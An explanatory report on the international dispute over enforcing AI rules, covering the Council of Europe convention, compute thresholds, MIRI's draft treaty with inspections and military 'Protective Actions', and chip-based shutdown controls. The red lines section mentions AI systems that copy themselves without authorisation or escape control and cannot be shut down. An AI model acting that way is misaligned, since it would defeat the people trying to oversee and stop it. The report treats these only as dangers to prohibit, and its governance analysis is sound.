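# The dispute over enforcing and verifying international AI rules

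## What exactly do advocates of international AI rules disagree about?

Advocates of international AI rules are governments, researchers, campaigners and companies who think national law alone cannot manage the risks of advanced AI. They disagree about whether and how to enforce such rules. Enforcement advocates want binding international rules backed by inspections and penalties. Dialogue advocates want states to work mainly through talks, shared science, standards and voluntary commitments. Others want states to be able to check on one another before they debate penalties. A few expect no treaty between rivals and rely on deterrence instead.

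*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) draws the usual arguments for going beyond national law from a series of treaty proposals. They argue that no country can check compliance alone because the supply chain for AI hardware crosses borders, that the harms also cross borders, and that competing states have a reason to skimp on safety. Governments have so far produced mostly advice. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) cites a count by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, of more than 1,300 AI policies worldwide, the vast majority of them non-binding.

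### Binding, verified, enforced

People often treat three questions as one: whether a rule is legally binding, whether anyone can tell if a state is following it, and whether a state that breaks it faces any consequences.

A binding rule is one that a state has a legal duty to follow, even if no one can punish a breach. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a state or company that creates no legal duty. Verification is how one party gains confidence that another is keeping a rule, for instance through inspectors, records or satellite pictures. Enforcement is what others do to stop, reverse or punish a breach they have found. A sanction is a penalty short of force, such as a trade restriction, asset freeze or visa ban.

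It is easy to confuse "binding" with "enforceable". *The AI Governance Arms Race* (Csernatoni, 2024), an article for the think tank Carnegie Europe, calls the Council of Europe's AI convention "legally enforceable" and a paragraph later faults it for lacking a robust enforcement mechanism. The convention is legally binding, but it does lack such a mechanism, so "enforceable" is the wrong word.

Every combination of answers exists somewhere or did until recently, though most of the examples come from outside AI.

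| Rule | Binding in law? | Can others check? | Penalty for a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Yes | Yes, international inspectors visit nuclear sites | Sometimes: the UN Security Council sanctioned Iran in 2006 |
| New START, a US–Russian nuclear arms treaty that expired in February 2026 | Yes, until it expired | Yes, the treaty allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year | None in the treaty |
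| World Trade Organization rules | Yes | No inspectors; members complain about each other | Yes, trade retaliation |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Yes, once in force | Barely; states report on themselves | None |
| Financial Action Task Force standards on money laundering | No | Yes, visiting reviewers from other countries | Yes, a public blacklist and financial countermeasures |
| Vienna Document on military openness in Europe | No | Yes, short-notice inspections | None |
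| Missile Technology Control Regime | No | No | Yes, the United States sanctions foreign firms under its own law |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | No | Barely; companies publish their own safety protocols | None |

Governments work hard to stay off the money-laundering blacklist, even though the standards behind it are not in a treaty. The AI convention is a treaty but has nothing comparable to that blacklist.

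The Council of Europe's convention is the first binding international treaty on AI. The Council, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). States that join must keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, assess the risks, and give people a way to complain. Each state appoints its own overseer and reports on its own efforts within two years of joining and periodically after that. States that disagree about what the text requires negotiate with each other. The treaty provides for no inspections or fines. ICT4Peace's *The first international treaty on AI governance* adds that the conference of member states, which is supposed to follow up on these commitments, has no fixed schedule of meetings.

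The convention's exemptions matter as much. It does not cover national defence, states need not apply it to activities that protect national security, and each state chooses how to deal with private companies. It also exempts most research and development on systems not yet in use, so it hardly applies to building new and more powerful models, the activity that worries enforcement advocates most.

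Hoxtell, who interviewed participants in the negotiations, attributes the weakness to a bargain. Many EU governments and the European Commission preferred wide membership to a demanding text. The United States, supported by Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, pressed for flexibility, especially in how the text treated companies. Civil-society groups such as AlgorithmWatch and Access Now warned that the result could end up as only a declaration of principles.

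As of late 2026, the convention binds no one. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 21 signatories in late October, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. Because the EU is not a member state, at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from member states. A waiting period of at least three months then follows.

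Under the general law of treaties, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its object and purpose while deciding whether to ratify it. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in a Hungarian business outlet, reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls a treaty at this stage "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of binding law but is, for now, mostly a signal.

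### Why the proposals count computing power

The strictest proposals are about how developers build AI, and nearly all focus on compute, the computing power used to train or run AI systems.

A modern AI model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers. In training, computers feed it text, images or other data, measure how far its output is from the desired output, adjust the numbers slightly, and repeat this an enormous number of times. Inference is using the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program. One answer takes little computing, but a popular model produces billions of them, and newer models also use extra inference on hard problems. Training and inference both run mostly on AI chips, which do many multiplications at once. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centres, buildings with heavy electricity supply and cooling. Because the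 chips differ in speed, analysts often measure hardware in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. An H100 chip is rated at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and achieves perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 10,000 of them perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month.

A FLOP threshold sets an amount of training compute above which developers take on obligations. Compute serves as a proxy for risk because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, a regularity that researchers call scaling laws, and more capable models can do more harm. Measuring the harm directly would be better, but the existing tests, known as evaluations, are immature. Scholefield and colleagues point out that results can change with the wording of the test, and that nobody can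 list in advance every capability that might prove dangerous. A regulator can also apply a compute threshold before a model is trained, when there is nothing yet to test. Most proposals therefore use the threshold as a first filter, to pick out the models that deserve closer examination.

Chips are also a practical target for regulation because they are physical objects that inspectors can count, while counting copies of an algorithm is close to hopeless. Few firms can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how such agreements could work technically, describes the bottlenecks: the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms produce the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits.

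Advocates also disagree about where to set the compute threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ FLOP, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶. Most of the international proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set lower thresholds. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil suggested 10²¹, Tolga Bilge 10²³, Robert Trager and colleagues 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI 10²⁵. By the arithmetic above, one H100 can perform 10²¹ FLOP in a month, and a thousand can perform 10²⁴. The proposals also differ on what happens above the threshold. In Bilge's plan, only a joint international laboratory could build models beyond 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could go beyond 2.5 × 10²⁵.

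Compute thresholds have known faults, and their supporters admit most of them. Scaling laws are observed patterns that could weaken. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, so each year more capable models fall below a fixed threshold. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who favour thresholds, would revise them as often as every couple of months. Specialists also disagree about whether to count only the first, largest phase of training or to include later refinement and inference. The alternatives have problems too. There is no standard way to measure the quality of training data, and a model's abilities are hard to predict before it exists.

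### Who wants what

Binding limits with sanctions appeal most to people who fear that humans will lose control of AI. Supporters include Miotti's group ControlAI, PauseAI, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Their plans rely largely on controlling the hardware. MIRI researchers have drafted a treaty against the premature creation of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if they judged the risk unacceptable. The idea has some support in mainstream politics. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* reports that in November 2026 the European Parliament voted 405 to 133 for a resolution that,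 among much else, asks for an international agreement on technologies with global security implications, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation.

Most existing institutions offer dialogue and voluntary commitments. The OECD has AI principles, the G7 has a code of conduct for developers, and the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. Hoxtell places the United States and the United Kingdom among the governments that prefer a light approach. When the Council of Europe consulted on its treaty in 2021, some respondents, particularly from companies and technical communities, worried that rigid rules would stifle innovation or fall behind the technology. Others argued that self-regulation could supplement binding rules or replace them.

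Advocates who put verification or transparency first worry that a government will not limit itself if it cannot tell whether its rival is doing the same. They would build the means of checking now, or at least require developers to disclose more, and settle the penalties later, in some versions by agreed stages. This is more a research programme than a camp. Wasil, Ben Harack, Mauricio Baker and their colleagues have catalogued methods of checking, from satellites to features built into chips. The membership also overlaps with that of other groups, since Wasil co-authored the proposal for the 10²¹ FLOP cap.

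Deterrence needs no agreement between states. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out the best-known version in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that if a rival raced towards overwhelming superiority in AI, a great power would sabotage the project, by cyberattack or, as a last resort, by striking data centres. Because each side expects this, each has a reason to hold back. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Under this approach, states monitor each other without needing permission, using their own satellites and signals intelligence, known as national technical means.

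Part of this disagreement is about which danger to address first. Someone who expects AI to cause human extinction wants to stop certain systems before anyone builds them, and a cap on training is a natural way to do that. A cap would not help a person who was refused a loan by a small, biased program. The Council of Europe convention could help that person if their country joined and applied it properly, but it would not stop a dangerous training run. People worried about misuse, such as a cyberattack or the making of a biological weapon with AI's help, also focus on who can get hold of a capable model and with what safeguards.

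For people concerned with inequality between countries, the pressing question may be access. Scholefield and colleagues leave global inequality out of their review because the treaty proposals do not directly apply to it, but the UN does address it. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) report in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that Secretary-General António Guterres used the Geneva meeting to announce a Global Fund for AI and a network to help countries build their own capacity.

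Advocates' fears only loosely match the remedies they favor, though. Hickok and colleagues write from a human-rights perspective and praise the UN's dialogue, but they also commend a 2021 report in which the UN's human rights office called for outright bans on AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law. Guterres has promoted dialogue on AI in general while demanding that international law prohibit machines that kill without human involvement.

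## Why do some advocates say rules need sanctions behind them?

Advocates of enforcement argue that a state or company that breaks a limit on AI while its rivals obey it may gain a large lead, and that what it builds could endanger everyone, including those who kept to the limit. Rivals who distrust each other have little reason to believe a promise alone. Advocates therefore say an agreement has to make violations likely to be detected and penalize those that are.

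The fullest statement comes from MIRI, where Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out the reasoning alongside a draft treaty. Anthony Aguirre made a similar case earlier the same year. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI put it to a general audience in June 2026, in the online magazine *Persuasion*. (Some web pages credit that essay to the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, whose seminar the magazine advertises above it, but the byline is Miotti's.)

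### From rivalry to penalties

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes an AI race among companies and governments. Companies hope to replace human labour and earn a large share of the roughly $100 trillion that the world economy produces each year. Governments talk in public about economic and scientific leadership but privately expect a military revolution comparable to nuclear weapons. Each fears that a rival will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that nobody else can resist it. Anyone who stops alone gives up the potential gains while the others continue.

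Scher and colleagues call this a collective action problem, in which each party does what makes sense for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. They point to Elon Musk, who has called AI a fundamental risk to the existence of civilisation but develops it anyway because he believes the race would go on regardless.

A ban on superintelligence that covered 90% of the capable developers might only delay its development, because the rest could continue. With most shared problems, a few holdouts do limited damage. If the countries that emit 90% of a pollutant clean up, for example, the air gets much better. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably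 catch up in a couple of years. Aguirre adds that developers can generally get round a ban in one country by moving to another.

How much it matters that every country takes part depends on how dangerous superintelligence would be. Scher and colleagues, who consider even a 10% risk of catastrophe unacceptable, cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences. In it, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Someone who expects the harms to be local and reversible has much less reason to insist on full participation. But even an AI that its makers could control perfectly would worry other governments, because the makers might use it against them.

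States that distrust each other cannot rely on a voluntary system. Scher and colleagues considered letting states volunteer their AI chips for monitoring, which would be easier politically. They rejected the idea because some owners would refuse and those who took part would not trust each other. China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips. In September 2026, when people inside the AI industry were calling for a slowdown, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

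Verification deals with secret breaches, but a state could also openly renounce the treaty and start training, and better inspections would reveal nothing new. Scher and colleagues propose answering an open breach with diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions first, then harsher measures if those fail. Miotti wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then build an international agreement on the principle of "trust but verify". If anyone outside the agreement tried to develop superintelligence, its members could respond with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation.

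Miotti thinks this would work because the industry is easy to find. A few firms control chip production, and the data centres use as much power as small cities. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group, followed the construction of a large data centre in the United Arab Emirates using free satellite images. Miotti also thinks the opportunity is temporary, because as algorithms improve and hardware shrinks, building superintelligence may within a few years take so few resources that nobody could monitor it.

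Aguirre would put most of the penalties on companies. In the chapter *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre proposes that governments cap the total compute behind any AI output at 10²⁷ FLOP, more than any model had used when the essay appeared in March 2025, and the speed at which a system runs at 10²⁰ FLOP a second. Developers of systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous would face strict liability, so they would pay for harm even if they had not been careless. In some cases their executives would face criminal charges. An international agreement would set the limits, but national governments could enforce them, as they do under many treaties.

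### A worked illustration

A short calculation shows how detection and penalties work together. Its numbers are invented for illustration and do not estimate any real state's incentives.

Suppose a state gains G if it cheats and nobody notices. Others detect the breach with probability p, and if they do, they stop the project and the state loses S. Its expected gain is (1 − p)G and its expected loss is pS, so cheating pays when

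(1 − p)G > pS.

S must therefore exceed G × (1 − p)/p to deter the state. The table's middle column gives this threshold for three chances of detection. The last column assumes instead that the state keeps its gain even after others detect the breach, so S must exceed G/p.

| Chance of detection | Sanction needed if others stop the project in time | Sanction needed if the state keeps its gain |
|---|---|---|
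| 10% | More than 9 × G | More than 10 × G |
| 50% | More than G | More than 2 × G |
| 90% | More than one ninth of G | More than 1.11 × G |

Inspections and sanctions can substitute for each other. A treaty with intrusive inspections can manage with mild penalties, while one that relies on occasional satellite pictures needs severe ones. Raising the chance of detection from 10% to 20% cuts the necessary sanction from nine times the gain from undetected cheating to four times. But a treaty needs some of both, because a penalty makes no difference if cheating is never detected, and without a penalty, cheating is worth trying whenever it might go undetected.

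Timing matters most where inspections are good. At a 90% chance of detection, the sanction has to be ten times larger if inspectors discover the violation too late to take the gain away. With AI, the discovery could easily come too late. MIRI's draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. At the speeds given earlier, 10,000 H100 chips would reach that total in about three days, so an inspector who visited once a month could miss the whole run. Scher and colleagues also want to stop dangerous systems before anyone trains them, because once such a model exists, governments also have to control its use, which requires more invasive measures.

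The deterrent effect of a sanction depends on the loss that a state expects, which may be much smaller than the one written in a treaty. If a government thinks there is only an even chance that other countries will impose a sanction, they must threaten one twice as large to have the same effect. The government has some reason for doubt, since trade sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them.

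Another way to deter cheating is to reduce G. Aguirre suggests on-chip mechanisms that would let a chip do only a limited amount of work before it needed fresh permission. Whoever issued the permissions, by default the company that sold the chip, could then shut down a forbidden project by withholding them. If the mechanisms couldn't be bypassed, a state that seized a data centre full of these chips would gain very little, but a state that made its own chips could leave the mechanisms out.

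### What penalties cannot deter

For some governments, the gain from breaking the rules may be close to unlimited. Writing in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib say participants in the US–China AI race believe that winning might bring unassailable military dominance and that coming second could mean annihilation if war followed. Goldstein and Salib consider the race misguided, but a government that sees the stakes this way will not drop out because sanctions might hurt its exports. It may also expect the sanctions to end once it has won, since few countries would dare to keep them up against a dominant power.

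Aguirre concedes part of this in a note to *Keep the Future Human*, writing that the record of preventing major powers from developing a technology they strongly want "isn't great". Aguirre's example of successful restraint is that armies have voluntarily refrained from breeding cloned or genetically engineered soldiers. Aguirre's plan accordingly begins with at least the United States and China each deciding, for their own reasons, not to build superintelligence. An agreement with verification and enforcement would come only after that, to assure each of them that the other is not secretly going ahead.

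At the other extreme, a government convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone has nothing to gain by building it, and would hold back even without inspectors. Miotti comes close to saying that every government is in this position, arguing that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, developing a technology that could overpower any state and threaten extinction. If all governments saw it that way, there would be little need for sanctions.

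Such a government might still start a secret project out of fear, if it suspected that a rival had one and thought its own would be less reckless. In what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, so only an outside penalty or reward will hold them to a deal. In an assurance game, each side would rather cooperate if the other does too, and cheats only for fear of being the only one to keep its word. Evidence that the other side is complying largely solves an assurance game, and threats add less. Much of what Scher and colleagues and Aguirre write about verification concerns this kind of reassurance, which is a good argument for inspections but a weaker one for sanctions.

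Enforcement advocates reply that governments and companies will not all judge the danger correctly. Scher and colleagues say that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt, and that if only the cautious stop, the others will carry on. Another invented example shows that a disagreement far smaller than the one among experts can lead one government to stop and another to continue. Suppose a government values success at V and counts a catastrophe as a loss of 10V. Building superintelligence looks worthwhile to it if it puts the chance of catastrophe below one in eleven, or about 9%. A government that estimates 10% will stop voluntarily, while one that estimates 5% expects a net gain of 0.45V and goes ahead.

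Having more developers makes this worse, because the most optimistic one in effect decides for everyone. If ten developers could build such a system, and each independently had a 10% chance of deciding it was safe enough, the chance that at least one would go ahead would be about 65%.

This is a good reply, but it supports sanctions only against some violators. A credible penalty can deter a government that expects a modest net gain, such as the government with the 5% estimate. If a government is sure it can control superintelligence and dominate the world with it, anyone determined to stop it would have to block or disrupt the project itself, because penalties would not deter it. Sanctions also look more promising against smaller countries, which buy their chips abroad and need access to larger economies, than against the United States or China. Those two lead the coalition in MIRI's draft,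 so if either cheated, the other would be mainly responsible for punishing it. Scher and colleagues discuss sanctions partly as a way to bring in reluctant third countries, and Miotti's penalties are aimed at outsiders.

### The red lines campaign and its deadline

The best-known public demand for enforceable limits is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Its signatories urge governments to agree on things AI must never do or be used for, and to have these red lines working "with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. According to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*, more than 200 people signed at the start, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but not those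 companies' chief executives. By mid-2026 the campaign had more than 300 prominent supporters, including Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the international body that polices the ban on chemical weapons.

The campaign leaves the choice of specific red lines to scientists and diplomats. Its examples include letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, systems that copy themselves without human authorisation, and systems that nobody can shut down if they escape control. According to InfoCom's Greek news report *Παγκόσμια συμμαχία απαιτεί δεσμευτικά όρια για την αποτροπή κινδύνων από την ΤΝ* (2025), Niki Iliadis, one of the two lead organisers, wants an independent global institution "with teeth" to define, monitor and enforce the limits.

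The organisers propose a treaty, an international body modelled on the nuclear inspectorate to check compliance, and national regulators who would license advanced systems and penalise violators at home. The severe penalties they describe would fall on companies. Their explanation does not cover what other countries should do about a government that lets its own companies break the rules.

In 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Western and Chinese researchers, produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. Its signatories proposed that a country should have access to global markets only if an international audit found that its AI regulations met global standards. This would be a sanction on states, and senior Chinese scientists supported it.

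The campaign's signatories asked for a working agreement by the end of 2026, but the organisers' own timetable had governments only opening negotiations by then, through either a General Assembly resolution or a joint statement by willing ministers. Before then, the organisers wanted states to endorse some initial red lines at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Instead, 86 countries, including the United States and China, backed a non-binding declaration without concrete commitments, according to TRT World's *Nations call for trustworthy, secure AI in New Delhi declaration* (2026). The organisers also hoped that the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva in July would end with a document defining the lines. The next session of that dialogue is in May 2027, well after the campaign's deadline, according to dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*.

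The campaign's best news came in September, when the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a statement that 22 political leaders endorsed, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa. The leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems reach defined levels of capability. But the statement is not binding and does not open negotiations. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists the United States, China, Britain and France among the countries whose leaders had not signed.

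The American position was blunter. President Trump told the General Assembly that America would have nothing to do with any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The next day, at the Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned against letting international dialogue "drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) also describes a narrow US–Chinese deal on AI incidents from the same period.

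After years of diplomacy over a red line on autonomous weapons, governments meeting in Geneva on 21 November gave themselves until 2028 to work on a possible accord, without committing to binding rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that activists blamed Russia and the United States, and that most countries supported work towards a treaty. Two days later, Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, "within the next year" (quoted in Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). In early December 2026, with under a month left, governments had not agreed on the red lines.

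The failure does not refute the case for penalties, because no government has yet tried an AI agreement with penalties and seen them fail. It does show that Washington and Beijing had not both decided to hold back, which is Aguirre's starting condition. Miotti admits that Washington has little appetite for international cooperation, but replies that people once said the same about nuclear non-proliferation, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The comparison is imperfect, because several more countries have acquired the bomb since then. Scher and colleagues also accept that the political will does not exist. They would start with transparency and confidence-building measures and work up to the full agreement in stages.

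## How would the strictest proposals punish a violation?

Scher and colleagues give the most detailed answer in their draft agreement of November 2025. Articles X to XII cover the steps from a first complaint to, in the worst case, an air strike. Two bodies run the agreement. The Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, makes the political decisions. The Coalition Technical Body, an inspectorate whose head the Council appoints, collects declarations and coordinates the checking.

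### From complaint to inspection

Suppose satellite images show a warehouse in a member country giving off far more heat than a warehouse should. An engineer who worked there then tells a foreign embassy that it holds 10,000 undeclared H100 chips. Article X provides for both kinds of evidence. Members may monitor each other with their own satellites and signals intelligence, and they promise not to hide things from this monitoring. They must also protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum, and mistreating one is a further violation.

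Under Article XI, any member can raise a concern with the suspected country, which has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. Scher and colleagues borrowed this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention but halved its ten-day deadline for an explanation because AI moves quickly. They think even five days may be too long.

If the explanation does not satisfy the complaining country, it can ask the Council for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to the suspected site. Once the Council agrees, the host country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials from other members may watch the site and search anyone who leaves it. The host and the complaining country must both approve the inspectors, so the Technical Body keeps lists of acceptable inspectors. No country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the Council changes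 the limit.

Even if nobody stalls, this takes about six days plus the Council's deliberations, for which the draft sets no deadline. By then the warehouse could have used twice the compute that the draft allows for a training run. But Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below the level at which they expect danger from current algorithms, and the same warehouse would need more than nine months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. A country can also skip the request for an explanation and ask for an inspection at once.

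Slow responses to violations become more dangerous as an agreement ages. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between two leading AI powers in which both keep accumulating chips, so a secret project can reach the most advanced level allowed under the pause in less time each year. In the paper's example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but less than six months two years later. Cooperation remains workable for longer if the other side can respond quickly to a secret advance.

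### What happens to a violator

If inspectors find the chips and the Council decides the country broke the agreement, the Council can require extra monitoring, make the country give up hardware, or call for sanctions. Unlike sanctions alone, taking the chips away also makes it harder to cheat again. The draft has no scale that matches penalties to offences.

Researchers who do forbidden work face separate penalties at home, which each government must make severe enough to deter them. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that members might explore extending the idea of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence.

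The Council can also recommend what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks to sabotage a project, the seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. But under Article XII, a member may act alone without the Council's permission if there is credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the agreement, is developing superintelligence or is about to start. It should first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, but it may skip these in an emergency or when time is short.

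Under Article II, any unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", which makes force easier to justify. A company that secretly trained a model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, somewhat less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, would fall under that rule whatever its real purpose. Protective Actions must be necessary and proportionate, which ought to rule out bombing a data centre over such a model. But the draft does not specify how far past the limit a project must go before an attack becomes proportionate.

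An attacking country has to publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions on which it will stop. It must not use the attack to take territory or change a government, and it must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". Other members promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews the attack afterwards and can penalise the attacker if it finds it unjustified.

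Many agreements leave the threat of force implicit. Scher and colleagues state it explicitly because they consider deterrence central to their proposed agreement and think clear rules might prevent abuse. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the military operations as narrow, targeted and available only if other methods fail.

### Leaving the agreement

A government that wanted to build superintelligence might prefer to leave the agreement first. Article XV allows a member to withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, wording that also appears in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The country must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable every cluster of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents, along with its equipment for making advanced chips. After it leaves, other countries may still take Protective Actions against it if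 credible evidence shows it is working towards superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues say these conditions go beyond what they could readily find in past treaties. They also admit that barriers to withdrawal are hard to make work, since sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A government that leaves in order to race has a strong reason to keep its chips, so someone else would have to take them away.

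The draft leaves out some stronger arrangements. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's clusters. New chips could need regular approval from several countries, which would stop approving the chips of any country that left the agreement. Members could also keep important infrastructure in third countries, where others could confiscate it.

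*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a much shorter notice period of four months. Finke imagines that an outsider acquires enough chips to match the leading members and begins building a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so members would need to be free of the agreement by then to stay ahead. Under MIRI's terms, they would be giving up their chips while the outsider installed its own. Finke also warns that a country is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little sovereignty.

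Finke wants members to be able to resume development if the agreement stops serving them, which should make them more willing to join, whereas Scher and colleagues want to ensure that a country cannot build superintelligence after leaving, because they fear that one departure would lead to others. In response to the worry about outsiders, MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could detect and deter their projects. If it could, Finke's scenario would be unlikely. Finke agrees that reliable control of outsiders' chips would change the calculation.

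### The veto

The Council can approve a challenge inspection only by consensus, so either of its first two members, the United States and China, can block one. Together they could order an inspection of a suspicious warehouse in Brazil, but either could refuse one on its own territory, because the draft does not require a Council member to recuse itself when it is the suspect.

Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention's rule is the opposite of theirs. Its inspections go ahead unless three-quarters of its Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop them, and neither the accusing country nor the accused may vote.

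MIRI's consensus rule applies to all "proactive" Council decisions. The draft does not define "proactive", but the term presumably covers orders to surrender chips and calls for sanctions.

| Step | Time limit | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint and explanation | 36 hours to acknowledge, 5 days to explain | Nobody |
| Challenge inspection | Access within 24 hours of the Council's decision | The United States and China |
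| Extra monitoring, surrender of chips, collective call for sanctions | None | Presumably the United States and China |
| One country's own sanctions | None | Only the country imposing them |
| Protective Actions | None | Only the country taking them; the Council reviews them later |

If the United States suspected China of breaking the rules, it could complain, impose its own sanctions or even attack without China's consent. But it would need that consent for an inspection that might show its suspicion was wrong. This is a serious flaw, because a mistaken attack is much worse than an unnecessary inspection.

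Scher and colleagues offer a partial answer in Article X, which provides for separate American and Chinese verification efforts that build on each country's intelligence agencies. The Technical Body must also give both governments everything it learns, unfiltered. Inspectors from both countries would be present at declared sites to approve the larger permitted training runs. Neither government would need a Council vote to learn what the other was doing in its declared data centres. If one refused an inspection elsewhere, the other could treat the refusal as a warning.

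That helps least with an undeclared site. Satellites may show that a building uses a lot of power, but they cannot show what the computers inside are calculating. Smaller members are even worse off because they have no vote on the Council, have no right to the Technical Body's full information, and cannot get an American or Chinese site inspected unless the suspected country agrees.

Copying the chemical weapons rule, which excludes the accuser and the accused from the vote, would remove the veto. But with only two Council members, nobody would be left to vote when one accused the other. Every inspection that either demanded of the other would go ahead, up to the limit of 20 a year. Scher and colleagues doubt that the great powers would join an agreement that did not serve their security interests, and they may refuse to join without a veto. But a narrower veto that let a Council member delay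 an inspection, but not prevent it, would reduce the chance of an attack based on a mistake.

### Penalties for companies

Two other strict plans focus more on punishing companies. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* begins with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models and a licensing system for those above a certain size. National regulators could shut down a training run or an entire project, permanently revoke a developer's licence, dismiss teams and prosecute individuals. In extreme cases they could dissolve the company and auction its assets. An international treaty would commit countries to these rules.

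*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments halt large training runs. It compares enforcement to taxation, where employers withhold tax from wages before anyone can evade it, and the authorities pursue unpaid tax later. Similarly, a chip could stop automatically when it reached its permitted amount of computing, and regulators could seize chips or impose fines if somebody got round the limit.

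Their later penalties rely heavily on the supply chain. A chipmaker that exceeded its quota could lose its production licence and its access to manufacturing tools and design software. Governments could restrict a violator's cloud services, or even its electricity and internet connection. Cloud providers that failed to check their customers could face fines, bans and criminal prosecution. Al Ramiah and colleagues point to TD Bank, which the US Treasury fined $1.3 billion in 2024 for failing to check its customers properly. Countries could also coordinate sanctions if inventories did not match or components went missing.

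An automatic shutdown would avoid the Council's veto, since nobody would have to vote after a violation. But the most tamper-resistant version needs several more years of research. Firmware, the software built into a chip, could limit existing chips within about a year, though Al Ramiah and colleagues rate its resistance to tampering as low.

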